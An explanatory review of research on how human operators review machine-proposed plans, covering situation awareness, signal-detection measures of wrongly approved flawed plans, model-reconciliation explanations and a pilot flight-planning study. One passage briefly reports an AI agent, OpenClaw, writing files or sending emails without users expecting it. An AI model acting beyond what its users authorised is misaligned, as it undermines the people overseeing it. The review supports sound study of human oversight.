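# How operators understand automated plans, and why detailed plan displays can lead them to approve bad ones

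## What does an operator have to judge when a machine proposes a plan?

In plan review, a person reads a machine's plan and decides whether the machine may carry it out. Pilots review flight paths, factory managers review production schedules, and programmers review the changes that a coding agent (a language model that edits software) proposes. This review is often the last check before the machine acts, and the person bases the decision on what the screen shows. They can miss a fact that should lead them to reject the plan, either because a short display omits it or because a long display includes it on a line they don't read.

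The EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) warned that adding a human to a decision process does not by itself ensure better outcomes. How much the human helps depends partly on what they can tell from the display, which experimenters can measure.

### Supervisory control

Engineers call the wider arrangement supervisory control. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, by Sheridan and Hennessy, defines it as the human activity of initiating, monitoring and adjusting processes that otherwise run automatically. The textbook *Engineering Psychology and Human Performance* (Wickens, Hollands and colleagues, 2015) credits the concept to Sheridan and Verplank, who in 1978 also proposed a scale of ten levels of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic. In the version on SKYbrary, an aviation safety site, a level 4 computer recommends one way to do the task, and a level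 5 computer executes that recommendation "when and if the human approves". Plan review is level 5 because the machine carries out its proposed plan once the person approves it.

Sheridan's *Automation* divides a human supervisor's work into six functions: planning, programming the machine, monitoring it, diagnosing problems, intervening, and learning from experience. When a machine does the planning instead, the supervisor has to judge a plan without having worked through the alternatives the machine discarded. The supervisor may also be prone to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion instead of checking it.

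Here, the operator is anyone who reviews the plan and can approve, change or reject it. The planner is the system that produces the plan, such as a search algorithm, an optimiser or a language-model agent. A plan is a set of actions, usually in order, intended to reach a goal with the time, fuel or other resources available.

A naval task from St. John, Manes and Osga (2002), in *A "Trust But Verify" Design for Course of Action Displays*, has all of these parts. An unknown aircraft enters the airspace. The software identifies which friendly aircraft could intercept it and by what routes, evaluates each option, and leaves the final choice to the user. The direct route may cross restricted airspace, and the detour may need more fuel than the aircraft has. Or the aircraft may have enough fuel for a quick visual identification but not for the escort the commander wants. Each of these is a plan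 flaw, meaning a property that makes the plan fail, break a constraint or miss the operator's goal. St. John and colleagues also point to factors that the algorithm may leave out, such as the pilot's experience, and the operator may be the only check on flaws involving them.

### A drone with too little battery

This report uses one invented example throughout. A delivery drone starts with 100 units of battery. The planner proposes a flight to customer A that uses 35 units, a flight on to customer B that uses another 35, and a flight home that uses 40. The total is 110 units, so the drone will run out of battery three quarters of the way through the flight home. Because of this flaw, the operator should reject the plan or change it.

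The operator might see this plan in any of three displays:

- An overview, which reads "deliver to A, deliver to B, return".
- A full log of 60 lines, covering every climb, turn, descent and release of a parcel. Each line is valid taken alone.
- A running battery total after each leg, which reads 65, 30, −10.

The plan is the same in all three cases. The displays differ in their level of detail (how finely they break the plan down) and in which facts they show the operator.

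### What the operator needs to know

Moses and Shamo (2013), in *A Knowledge-based Treatment of Human-Automation Systems*, separate two sources of an operator's knowledge. One is the display at that moment, and the other is the operator's mental model, an internal picture of the situation, the planner and the plan. According to Cannon-Bowers and Salas's summary of the psychological literature, these models let people predict and explain how a system behaves. An operator who believes that the planner always keeps enough battery for the flight home has a mental model of the planner, but in the drone's case that model is wrong.

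Operators judge a plan by combining what they see with what they already know. In Moses and Shamo's illustration, a driver reads 40 miles per hour on the speedometer, has just passed a sign for 25, and knows that speeding leads to tickets, so she can conclude that she risks a ticket. They set two minimum conditions for an operator's knowledge. It must be sound, meaning that what the operator takes as known is true, and adequate, meaning that the operator can always tell when the system's behaviour breaks its specification, even without knowing everything the system might do. They add that people can make only a few inferences in a limited time, so an operator may not reach a conclusion that takes many steps, even when every premise is on the screen.

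Their analysis assumes that the operator perceives the display correctly and that its format suits the task. The experiments on plan review mostly concern what happens when that assumption fails.

Human factors researchers usually call an operator's grasp of a situation "situation awareness". Endsley's definition divides it into three levels. In *Measuring Situation Awareness*, Moens, Lydon and colleagues (2026) found this definition in all fourteen systematic reviews they examined. At Level 1, the operator perceives the relevant facts, for example that the drone has 100 units and the legs use 35, 35 and 40. At Level 2, the operator understands what those facts mean, which is that the drone will have 30 units left after B but need 40 to get home. At Level 3, the operator projects what comes next and sees that the drone will land somewhere between B and home. An operator who reads every number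 correctly but doesn't add them up stops at Level 1.

Some critics regard situation awareness as only a label for a mixture of mental processes. It also predicts performance less well than its popularity suggests. Bakdash and colleagues (2021) pooled 678 effects from 77 papers and found an average correlation of 0.26 between measures of situation awareness and task performance, which accounts for about 7% of the variation in performance. The plausible range for individual effects ran from −0.15 to 0.60. A newer meta-analysis of 87 studies, *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), reports a moderate positive association. A display that raises operators' awareness scores may therefore still leave them approving bad plans, and researchers can find out only by counting their decisions.

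### How experimenters measure review

To count operators' mistakes, experimenters need to know which plans are bad, so they put a known flaw in some of the test plans and leave the others sound. An operator makes a wrong approval by accepting a plan whose flaw is serious enough that they should have rejected or changed it, and a wrong rejection by rejecting a sound plan. Experimenters calculate wrong approvals as a share of the flawed plans and wrong rejections as a share of the sound ones.

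*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) is a tightly controlled example of such a design, although its reviewers were five language models, not people. The researchers wrote 19 tasks, each with a correct recommendation and a flawed one that broke exactly one of the customer's requirements. In one task, the customer wants a French restaurant in Nashville with good food, good service and low prices. The flawed version recommends a restaurant in the third of four price tiers, and the evidence includes a review complaining of an $80 meal there. Both versions came with the same evidence, which was always visible, so missing information could not explain a missed flaw. A suspicious reviewer can reject a bad plan by luck, so the researchers also recorded the reason for each rejection. In 98% of the correct rejections, the stated reason identified the requirement that the recommendation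 had broken.

Decisions alone do not reveal what the operator understood, so many researchers also ask questions. Endsley (1988) introduced the best-known method in *Situation awareness global assessment technique (SAGAT)*. The experimenter freezes a simulation at moments the participant cannot predict, asks about the current state, its meaning and what will happen next, and scores the answers against those of experts who have full knowledge. In one flight simulator study, *The effect of working memory training on situation awareness*, researchers asked participants 38 questions over six freezes and had them turn away from the instruments to write their answers. According to *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars*, a good question is clear and relevant to the operator's task, and its answer is plainly right or wrong.

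SAGAT has the best evidence of the methods that Moens and colleagues compared. It detected a difference in awareness between two conditions in 85.5% of the 152 studies where theory predicted one, and in 94% of the 64 studies that used the method as designed. Some reviewers report that SAGAT's freezes can harm performance and alter awareness, but one review found no such harm in any of the 11 studies that looked for it.

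For a written plan, which doesn't move, the nearest equivalent to a freeze is a comprehension quiz, with questions such as how much battery is left after B and which leg uses the most. Hiding the plan during the quiz tests what the operator took in while deciding, whereas leaving it on the screen tests what they can find when prompted. An operator who approved the plan without noticing the −10 may easily find it when asked.

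Confidence ratings are easier to collect but harder to interpret. Moens and colleagues found that people's ratings of their own awareness mostly don't correlate with their scores on such questions, and seem to follow their confidence and workload instead. Confidence ratings for each decision are still useful for checking whether confidence drops when the decision is wrong. Among Chen and colleagues' model reviewers, one reported an average confidence of 91 out of 100 when it correctly accepted a recommendation and 76 when it wrongly rejected one. Another reported 95 and 94, so its confidence did not help identify its wrong rejections.

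### Why accuracy misleads

Suppose that 10 plans in 100 have a flaw. An operator who approves every plan without reading it is right 90% of the time but catches none of the flaws. A second operator reads the plans and rejects 6 of the 10 flawed ones, but also mistakenly rejects 9 of the 90 sound ones. With 4 wrong approvals and 9 wrong rejections, this operator is right 87% of the time, and so ranks below the first on overall accuracy despite catching more than half of the flawed plans.

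Signal detection theory avoids this by describing the operator with two numbers. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) apply it to human oversight of AI in general in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*. In plan review, the signal is a flaw in the plan. The two numbers are H, the share of flawed plans the operator rejects, and F, the share of sound plans the operator rejects. The wrong approval rate is 1 − H, and the wrong rejection rate is F.

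The theory supposes that every plan leaves the operator with a stronger or weaker impression that something is wrong. Flawed plans give a stronger impression on average, but the two sets overlap. The operator rejects whatever exceeds some threshold. If both sets of impressions follow normal curves of equal width, H and F are enough to recover the distance between the curves and the position of the threshold:

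d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −0.5[z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. The sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the two curves, which is zero for an operator who cannot tell flawed plans from sound ones. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves. The operator leans towards approval when c is positive and towards rejection when it is negative.

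The second operator above has H = 0.6 and F = 0.1. On the normal curve, z(0.6) = 0.25 and z(0.1) = −1.28, so d′ is about 1.5 and c is about 0.5. This operator is moderately able to spot flaws and leans towards approving.

The table scales the example up to 1,000 plans, 100 of them flawed. It compares the original operator's results with two invented outcomes after a designer changes the display.

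| Operator | Wrong approvals (of 100 flawed) | Wrong rejections (of 900 sound) | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 100 | 0 | 90.0% | none measurable | none measurable |
| Original display (H = 0.6, F = 0.1) | 40 | 90 | 87.0% | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| New display, more willing to approve (H = 0.4, F = 0.04) | 60 | 36 | 90.4% | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| New display, better able to tell (H = 0.8, F = 0.03) | 20 | 27 | 95.3% | 2.7 | 0.5 |

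Both new displays raise accuracy. The display in the third row does so only by making the operator more willing to approve plans, which also lets through 50% more flawed ones. The display in the last row makes flawed plans easier to tell from sound ones, so the operator approves fewer flawed plans and rejects fewer sound ones.

People's thresholds do seem to shift in this way. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people judge whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. Some worked alone, some saw an AI recommendation that was right 70% of the time, and some could explore the evidence without a recommendation. Accuracy and d′ did not differ reliably between the groups, but c was 0.19 to 0.34 lower in the three groups that saw a recommendation than in the group without AI. People who knew more about the task had a higher d′, but their knowledge had no effect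 on c. Participants were looking for a theme rather than a flaw, so a lower c means only that they needed less evidence to say a theme was present. Each person judged just ten items in the test phase, too few to rule out modest differences in d′.

Chen and colleagues' model reviewers moved the other way, toward rejection. Their accuracy fell from 0.80 without a trace (the machine's own account of the steps it took) to 0.70 with the most detailed traces, as wrong rejections rose from 39% to 60%. The reviewers were no worse at telling sound recommendations from flawed ones (d′ was 2.4 without a trace and 2.7 with the most detailed traces), but they became more inclined to reject both (c went from −0.9 to −1.6). However, the flaws were so easy that the models caught 99% of them even without a trace, so the test had little chance of showing whether a trace might hide harder flaws.

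Comparing values of c across studies requires checking which sign convention each one uses. In this report, a positive c means that a person tends to accept a machine's advice, but in *Beyond AI advice* (2026) a negative c means this.

No single value of c is right for every job. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the standard formula for the best threshold, which in the terms of plan review is:

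best threshold = (sound plans ÷ flawed plans) × (stake in a sound plan ÷ stake in a flawed plan)

The stake in a plan is the value of judging it correctly plus the loss from judging it wrongly. With 90 sound plans to 10 flawed ones and equal stakes, the operator should reject a plan only when the evidence is at least nine times likelier to come from a flawed plan than from a sound one. The operator with d′ of 1.5 and c of 0.5 rejects once the evidence is about 2.2 times likelier to come from a flawed plan. That would be the best policy if the stake in a flawed plan were about four times the stake in a sound one. For a drone over a city, a factor of four may well be too low.

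Rare flaws also distort the measurement. An operator who approves everything has H and F of exactly zero, for which z is infinite. The usual correction adds one half to each count of rejections and one to each count of plans. With 10 flawed plans and 90 sound ones, this gives an operator who approved everything without reading a d′ of about 0.85, when the correct value is zero. Equal numbers of flawed and sound plans remove this error, so experimenters have good reason to plant flaws in half of their test plans, as Chen and colleagues did. But when half the plans are bad and the stakes are equal, the best threshold falls from 9 to 1, and participants who notice how common the flaws are will probably become warier. Wrong approval rates in such experiments may well be lower than in ordinary work, where an operator can go weeks without meeting a bad plan.

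## How does an operator form a mental model of a plan and of the system that made it?

An operator notices a flaw when something in the plan clashes with what they expected, and their expectations come from their mental model. For the delivery drone, that model has three parts:

- the situation, such as how much charge the battery holds and where the customers are
- the planner, such as whether it minimises time or battery use, which limits it respects and what it leaves out
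- the plan, such as the order of the flights, which steps depend on earlier ones and how much battery each leg uses

A mistake in any part of the mental model can lead an operator to approve a bad plan, and correcting one part doesn't correct the others. A battery gauge would help an operator who thinks the battery is bigger than it is, but not one who wrongly assumes that the planner keeps a reserve.

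### How the display shapes beliefs about the situation

Operators learn much of what they know about the situation from the same screen that shows the plan. Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh varied what that screen contained in *Improving Human Situation Awareness in AI-Advised Decision Making*. Ninety online participants played a mission commander who had to execute or abort a probe's landing on Mars. All of them saw six charts of the proposed trajectory, showing, for example, heating rate and speed at each altitude. About two thirds also saw the conditions behind the trajectory: satellite positions, dust storms and the angle of entry. Each person made a decision, saw the AI's verdict and then decided again.

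Before the AI's verdict appeared, people who had not seen the conditions gave the same answer as the AI 60% to 85% of the time, compared with 80% to 95% for people who had seen them. After it appeared, agreement averaged about 90% at every level of information, because people who had not seen the conditions switched to the AI's answer more often. The AI was right in every trial, so switching always corrected a mistake and the final decisions looked equally good. If the AI had sometimes been wrong, people who knew less about the situation would probably have followed it into more mistakes, but the experiment could not test this. Requiring some participants to grade each trajectory chart as good, bad or maybe made no reliable difference.

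### What training and practice teach about the planner

Airline pilots train on their automation and use it every day, yet they can still have large gaps in their understanding of it. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, studied the Boeing 737-300's flight management system, a computer that works out a flight path from targets the pilots enter and then flies it. They collected incidents from 135 pilots, watched ten crews in training and tested 20 pilots in a simulator.

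In one incident, air traffic control told a crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000. The pilots did so but left the old cruising altitude in the computer. The aircraft later flew level past the point where it should have begun its descent. By the time the crew worked out why, the speed had fallen from 280 to 190 knots. They then started the descent themselves, and the computer took the aircraft down at 6,000 feet a minute to get back to its calculated path.

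Human factors researchers call this an automation surprise, which happens when a machine does something its operator did not expect. Nothing in the computer had broken, but the pilots had either forgotten the altitude entry or not known that the descent depended on it.

In the simulator, Sarter and Woods asked pilots how they would abort a takeoff at 40 knots. Below 64 knots, the automatic throttle pushes the engines back up to takeoff power unless the pilot disconnects it. Sixteen of the 20 pilots left out that step. Of the four who included it, one thought it was just standard procedure and did not know what it prevented. Most of the pilots had no trouble with routine tasks such as changing a route. Fourteen of the 20 had line experience in highly automated cockpits, about 1,000 hours on average, but they showed major differences from the six trainees on only three tasks. Sarter and Woods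 built the scenario around known trouble spots, so these error rates apply to hard cases, not to flying in general.

Practice may teach so little because pilots can get by without understanding the system. Sarter and Woods found that training gave them "recipes" for standard tasks, and that on the job they stuck to a few familiar methods and worked around the rest.

People infer a machine's objective from what it does, but according to *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (2017), everyday behaviour can leave them with a poor idea of it. On short routes, for example, a drone planner that keeps a battery reserve produces the same plans as one that ignores the battery. An operator who has approved a hundred short deliveries can't tell from them which planner they are using, though they may well have come to trust it. The paper proposes training people with examples chosen to reveal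 the objective. For the drone, that could be a delivery just beyond its range.

Operators can form a mental model of an automated system without knowing how it is engineered. According to Decision Research's *Detecting and Mitigating Automation Surprise*, pilots need to know how the system obtains information, what it controls and what targets it is trying to reach. Users may find this harder to learn about a general-purpose AI agent, which can take many more kinds of action than a cockpit computer. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) describes users' surprise when one such agent, OpenClaw, wrote files or sent emails without warning.

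### Working out why the plan looks as it does

Each step in a plan needs certain conditions and creates others. The drone can release a parcel at B only if it has reached B and still has the parcel on board. A display could show every such condition, but Chakraborti, Fadnis and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizations for an Explainable Planning Agent*, found that such a display quickly becomes cluttered. Their software greys out any condition that the plan does not need to be optimal, which in their example was 11 out of 30. It identifies these conditions from the planner's own description of the task. If that description lacks one of the operator's goals, the software could grey out a condition that matters for that goal.

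Even when people have all the relevant facts, they can misjudge which ones make a plan slow or impossible. *How Humans Explain the Difference in the Quality of Plans* (Krarup, Coles and colleagues, 2026 ICAPS conference on automated planning) reports a study in which 20 people received four planning problems and the best plan for each. For every problem, they explained why each of two added constraints made the plan longer or the problem unsolvable, producing 160 explanations.

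The researchers wanted to know whether people explain such differences through abstractions, which are versions of the problem with some detail or limit removed. In one problem, a truck has to deliver meat to a butcher and cereal to a grocer. A refrigerated truck drives 10 minutes to the grocer and then 15 to the butcher (25 minutes total). An unrefrigerated truck has to deliver the meat within 21 minutes, so it drives 20 minutes to the butcher and then 15 to the grocer (35 minutes total). Without the spoilage limit, both trucks could take the 25-minute route, so the limit explains the ten-minute difference.

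Krarup and colleagues score an abstraction with two formulas:

convergence = 1 − (gap between the plans after removing the limit ÷ gap before)

perturbation = change in the original plan's cost ÷ the original plan's cost

Removing the spoilage limit closes the whole gap, so convergence is 1. It doesn't change the refrigerated truck's plan, which is the one the person asked about, so perturbation is 0. Both values are ideal for an abstraction.

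Of the 160 explanations, 151 (94%) contained at least one abstraction, and 123 gave a cause instead of only describing how the plans differed. The researchers had expected each explanation to rest on a single abstraction, but only 71 of the 151 did. Of the 265 abstractions they identified, 159 closed the gap completely, 58 closed part of it, and 48 had no effect on it. Of the 159 that closed it completely, 127 also left the original plan's cost unchanged.

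The coders counted an abstraction whenever a participant cited a limit that could be removed from the problem, so the 94% is evidence that people point to specific limits, but not that they work through a simplified problem in their heads.

The 48 irrelevant abstractions matter more for plan review. In 21 of them, participants blamed a delay in a satellite problem on the time needed to switch an extra instrument on or off or to calibrate it. Those steps could run alongside others and did not cause the delay. The participants had the full description of the problem and still misjudged which steps determined the plan's length. An operator with the same misunderstanding could approve a schedule because it shortens a step that does not affect the plan's length. The study did not test this, because its participants explained plans rather than approving or rejecting them.

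### Comparing the plan with one's own

Operators who know the job can also compare a plan with what they would have done. In *Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies*, Westin, Borst and Hilburn (2013) gave 16 professional air traffic controllers advice on how to keep aircraft apart. According to the magazine Leonardo Times, half of the advice replayed the controller's own earlier solution to the same conflict, and half was a colleague's different but workable solution. Controllers accepted their own solutions more often and responded to them faster.

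Since the colleagues' solutions also worked, the extra rejections were mostly a matter of style. The comparison is also unreliable because controllers sometimes rejected their own solutions. TU Delft's *MUFASA 2*, the summary of a follow-up project, reports that they had rejected 61 of 256 replays of their own solutions, or 24%. They may be inconsistent from one day to the next, or they may dislike advice from any source. *Automation transparency and personalized decision support* (2016), a later experiment with nine trainees, found a difference in the same direction, but it was not statistically significant, which is unsurprising with so few people.

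None of these studies tested what happens when the operator's own plan is bad. If a drone operator would also have planned to fly to A, B and home on one battery, the planner's flawed plan will look familiar and reassure them.

### When the planner optimises something else

A plan can also look wrong because the planner has a different goal. The US Navy ran into this when it developed software to plan missions for unmanned vehicles. Experienced operators questioned the plans, had difficulty specifying missions in the form that the software required, and could not see why it planned as it did. Linegang, Stoner and colleagues (2006), in *Human-Automation Collaboration in Dynamic Mission Planning*, proposed an explanation based on three kinds of goal:

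- Explicit goals are those the commander enters, such as identifying threats in a region.
- Implicit goals stay in the commander's head, such as not alerting the enemy.
- Pre-programmed goals come with the software, such as using as little fuel as possible.

The commander judges the mission by its explicit and implicit goals, while the software optimises for the explicit and pre-programmed ones. When the implicit and pre-programmed goals conflict, a plan can score very well on the software's measure and still be unacceptable to the commander. The two assessments diverge further as the mission goes on and the software keeps adjusting the plan.

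A display designed on the usual advice, which is to show experts what they say they need, will tend to leave out the pre-programmed goals. Experts ask for information about their own goals, and the pre-programmed ones are those they most need to learn about. Linegang and colleagues therefore started from the mission's requirements, which are to gather intelligence, stay secret and protect the vehicles. Their prototype map draws one boundary where the enemy might detect a vehicle and another where the vehicle might come to harm. Late in a mission, when secrecy matters less, a commander may be willing to cross the detection boundary while the software still avoids both. Drawing the boundaries separately lets the commander see what the software is avoiding and change its instructions.

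The evidence for this design is thin. Linegang and colleagues showed the prototype to several groups of experts but did not measure any decisions. Experts who knew the Navy's planning software were generally positive, and those who knew it less well also criticised some of the underlying ideas. The researchers' theory predicts harsh criticism of any feature that displays pre-programmed goals, and they used the theory to decide which complaints to act on, so it is hard for complaints to count against it. Only a test with flawed plans could show whether the display helps operators reject them.

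### Model reconciliation

*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) describes the mismatch between operator and planner mathematically. A model M of a planning problem consists of a starting state, a goal and a set of actions. Each action has a cost, conditions that must hold before it, and effects. C(π, M) is the total cost of plan π in model M, or infinity if the plan cannot reach the goal. C_min(M) is the lowest cost of any plan in M.

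The planner works with a model M_R (R for robot), and the human judges the result with a model M_H. The plan needs explaining when

C(π, M_R) = C_min(M_R), but C(π, M_H) > C_min(M_H)

In words, the plan is the best one in the planner's model, but in the human's model it is either worse than some alternative or impossible. An explanation is a set of changes E to the human's model. It is complete if the plan becomes optimal there:

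C(π, M_H + E) = C_min(M_H + E)

Every change must bring M_H closer to M_R. The smallest complete set is the "minimally complete explanation".

For the drone, flying to A, on to B and home takes 110 units of battery. Flying to A and back (70 units), swapping the battery, and then flying to B and back (80 units) takes 150. Suppose the battery holds 100 units, which matches the planner's model, but the operator thinks it holds 120.

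| Model | Battery capacity | One trip | Two trips with a swap | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner (M_R) | 100 | impossible | 150 | two trips |
| Operator (M_H) | 120 | 110 | 150 | one trip |
| Operator after the explanation | 100 | impossible | 150 | two trips |

The planner proposes two trips, and the operator thinks this wastes 40 units. One change to the operator's model, "the battery holds 100 units", makes the plan optimal in that model too. The operator may also not know that the police have closed the airspace over a stadium, but if neither plan goes near the stadium, the smallest explanation leaves out the closure.

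The plan could also look impossible instead of wasteful. An operator who knows the correct capacity but doesn't know the drone can swap batteries would think it has only 100 units for 150 units of flying. The explanation would then be "the drone can swap batteries at home".

To find the smallest explanation, the software starts from the human's model and makes one change at a time, checking after each whether the plan has become optimal. Chakraborti and colleagues tested this by deleting parts of a model at random and treating the damaged copy as the human's. In problems about stacking blocks, with ten differences between the models, the smallest explanation needed only two or three changes. In delivery problems with five differences, it needed four or five, so it was little or no shorter than a list of every difference. The search can also be slow. On one block problem, it took 18 seconds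 with three differences and almost two hours with ten.

A short explanation can stop working when the person learns something new. In the researchers' example, a robot called Fetch has to tuck in its arm and crouch before it moves, or it may topple. Tucking the arm also makes it crouch. A person who knows none of this wonders why the plan includes a tuck, and the shortest explanation is that moving requires a tucked arm. If the person later learns that moving also requires a crouch, the plan seems to lack a step, because they don't know that tucking also makes the robot crouch. A longer explanation that covers the crouch from the start avoids this problem.

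The method requires a model of what the human believes, and Chakraborti and colleagues assumed that the software has this model, M_H, in full. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) calls this unrealistic for robots that assist people, since nobody will write out their whole mental model. It instead uses a language model to predict, from the user's question, where the user's model differs from the robot's. Several explanations can also tie for the fewest changes. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) reports that people value such explanations differently even when they are equivalent in theory, so counting changes is not enough to decide which one to show.

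### When the planner's model is the wrong one

If the two battery figures are swapped, the battery holds 120 units in the planner's model, while the operator correctly believes it holds 100. The planner proposes the single trip of 110 units, which is optimal in its model. The operator rightly thinks the trip is impossible. The smallest explanation is "the battery holds 120 units". An operator who accepts it will approve a flight that runs out of power on the way home.

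This explanation meets every condition in the definition, which compares M_H with M_R but neither of them with the real drone. The method therefore corrects the operator's mistakes when the planner's model is accurate, but replaces a correct belief with a false one when the model is wrong. The running battery total from the previous section may not help either. If the software calculates it from the planner's figure, it will show 85, 50, 10 instead of 65, 30, −10.

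Later work has mostly continued to treat the human's model as the one to correct. *On Model Reconciliation* (2022) drops the assumption that the robot knows the human's model, but still treats that model as an approximation of the robot's. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) describes explanation as bringing the user's model closer to the agent's.

The framework does allow the operator to object. Chakraborti and colleagues mention that the human may "negotiate" instead of accepting the change, for example to get the robot's model updated, and *Order Matters* (2020) notes that an explanation can turn into an error report if someone finds that the robot's model was wrong. An operator who has just read 100 on the battery's label could easily report the error, since the explanation includes the exact claim that is wrong, but one who only vaguely remembers the figure would probably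 assume that the software is right.

The wording of an explanation might help. Chakraborti and colleagues define M_H as the human's approximation of the planner's model, so on a strict reading the explanation should be "the planner assumes that the battery holds 120 units". That sentence is true and could lead the operator to check the assumption, whereas "the battery holds 120 units" is false and could lead them to drop their own belief.

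John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, takes a more neutral approach to automation surprises that doesn't presume the operator is wrong. He describes the machine and the operator's mental model as two systems that move between states, and uses a program to search for sequences of events in which they diverge. Each divergence is a reason to consider changing the machine's design, the training or the procedures.

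The main user test of model reconciliation can't be used to estimate how often people accept a false explanation. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, a follow-up that shares the original paper's main title, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) ran two studies about a search-and-rescue robot whose map differed from its commander's. In one, 22 people explained the robot's plans by marking corrections on the commander's map. Most marked every difference when free to choose, and most gave something close to the smallest explanation when asked to keep it minimal.

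In the other study, 27 people played the commander and judged whether each of 12 plans was the best possible or only workable. They earned 50 points for a correct answer, and lost 20 for a wrong one and 5 for each explanation they requested. People who asked for explanations mostly answered correctly. When the plan was optimal on their own map, they still asked for an explanation about a third of the time. This suggests that they could not always find the best route themselves, although the theory assumes that they can.

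The researchers also considered having the robot choose the plan the commander expected, which would need no explanation. Those plans had an average cost of 16, compared with 5.5 for the robot's own best plans, so in this setting explaining the robot's plan was the much lower-cost option.

To discourage guessing, the researchers warned participants that they would lose 400 points for accepting a plan the robot could not carry out. But the set contained no such plans, and the robot's map was always the correct one, so no participant could wrongly approve a plan.

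## What does seeing the machine's plan first do to the operator's own judgement?

An operator who receives a finished plan may judge the situation differently from one who has to make a plan, even when both can look up the same facts. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) tested this with 30 airline pilots in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*. In one case, the planning tool proposed flying between two severe thunderstorms.

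### The flight-planning experiment

The pilots came from eight major airlines and had an average of 9,300 hours of commercial flying. In each case, the pilot was already in the air with bad weather on his route, and had to decide what the aircraft should do. One screen showed a map with the current weather and a one-hour forecast. The other listed the fuel, time and turbulence for each leg of a route. Ten pilots used each of three versions of the tool:

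- In the sketching version, the pilot built a route by clicking on navigation points, one leg at a time, and the computer filled in the altitudes, speeds, fuel and arrival times.
- In the constraints version, the pilot could also set the most turbulence and rain he would accept and ask for the shortest route within those limits.
- The automatic version had both of these features, and it also displayed a new route as soon as the case began, without the pilot asking. This route avoided all forecast turbulence and rain.

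Pilots in the automatic group were told that they could accept the suggestion, keep the original route or develop their own. All the pilots worked through the same four cases in the same order, thinking aloud.

The third case was a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio through scattered thunderstorms. Some of the storms reached 43,000 feet, and the aircraft could climb only to 33,000. The computer first suggested an eastern route between two large storms. Summer storms in Texas are volatile, and these two could have merged. A western route was better, but the computer suggested it only to pilots who said they would accept light turbulence and rain.

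One of the ten sketching pilots chose the poor eastern route, compared with three of the ten in the constraints group and four of the ten in the automatic group. With groups this small, a gap at least as large as one against four would turn up about 30% of the time even if the version of the tool made no difference (Fisher's exact test). However, Layton and colleagues had predicted before the experiment that some of the automatic group would choose this route because the computer suggested it. Their records of what the pilots looked at and said are better evidence of how the suggestion affected them than the counts are.

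The table gives the results for all four cases. Each cell lists the number of pilots out of ten in the sketching, constraints and automatic groups, in that order.

| Case | Computer's first suggestion | Chose that route (cases 1 and 3) or direction (cases 2 and 4) | Worked out routes in more than one direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | sound | 2 / 9 / 9 | 4 / 0 / 0 |
| 2 | sound | 6 / 9 / 10 | 8 / 5 / 4 |
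| 3 | poor | 1 / 3 / 4 | 5 / 3 / 9 |
| 4 | sound | 5 / 5 / 7 | 6 / 5 / 9 |

### How a suggestion changes the search

The first case shows most clearly how a computer's suggestion can narrow the search for a route. All 30 pilots went north around a line of storms. Of the 20 who could get a route from the computer, 18 took the one it suggested, which passed fairly close to the storms, and none worked out a southern route for comparison. Six of the ten pilots who sketched their own routes stayed further north, though both choices were reasonable.

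Layton and colleagues trace the difference to one point on the route, north of the storms, where the pilot could either turn towards the destination or continue east for another leg. The sketching pilots had to choose, so they zoomed in and saw that the direct leg ran close to the forecast storms. Several then began to wonder whether the forecast might be wrong. One said, "Let's take a look at how much further north we could go." Pilots in the automatic group saw a complete route on a map of the whole country, with good totals for time and fuel. Few of them had any reason to zoom in, so they missed the step at which the sketching pilots started to doubt the forecast. Half of the automatic group never displayed the network of airways that the route could have followed.

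In the third case, however, the automatic group searched more widely than the others. Nine of its ten pilots worked out routes on both sides of the storms, and four chose the poor route anyway. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a fuller report of the same experiment, Smith, McCoy and colleagues describe how several of them made that choice. They saw the suggested eastern route, worked out a western one, and rejected it only because it had moderate turbulence in the last third of the flight. With no other alternative in mind, they went back to the computer's route and showed no sign of having considered how the storms beside it might develop.

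The pilots compared the routes by the same criterion the planner had used. The computer had selected the eastern route because the forecast showed no turbulence along it, so that route would come out best in any comparison based on forecast turbulence. A pilot could find its flaw only by considering something the planner ignored.

One pilot who chose the eastern route this way said in the debriefing that he would prefer the western one. So did the sketching pilot who had chosen the eastern route without any suggestion. He had built it one leg at a time, moving away from the nearest storm at each step, and had never compared east with west. Both men could tell which route was better when they compared the two, so they knew enough to avoid the mistake. The sketching pilot's case also shows that operators can make bad plans on their own.

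Automation bias can lead an operator to fail to act because the machine gave no warning, or to act on wrong advice, as when approving a bad plan. "Automation bias" describes the four pilots' choice but doesn't explain it. Layton and colleagues make the same complaint about "overreliance", which they call too shallow to guide a designer. Urging these pilots to consider an alternative would have achieved little, because they had already considered one.

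The experiment can't show when a suggestion narrows the search and when it widens it. The automatic group explored least in the first two cases and most in the last two. The later suggestions may have looked more doubtful, but everyone saw the cases in the same order, so the pilots may also have learned to explore more as they went.

### Brittleness

In the third case, the planner mistakenly treated the forecast as certain. Layton and colleagues call such a system brittle, meaning that it works in the situations its designers anticipated but can fail badly in others. *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems* (Smith, McCoy and Layton, 1997) lists four sources of brittleness. Designers may fail to foresee a situation, deliberately simplify the task to save time or money, misjudge what the system will do in a situation they did foresee, or make errors when they build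 it.

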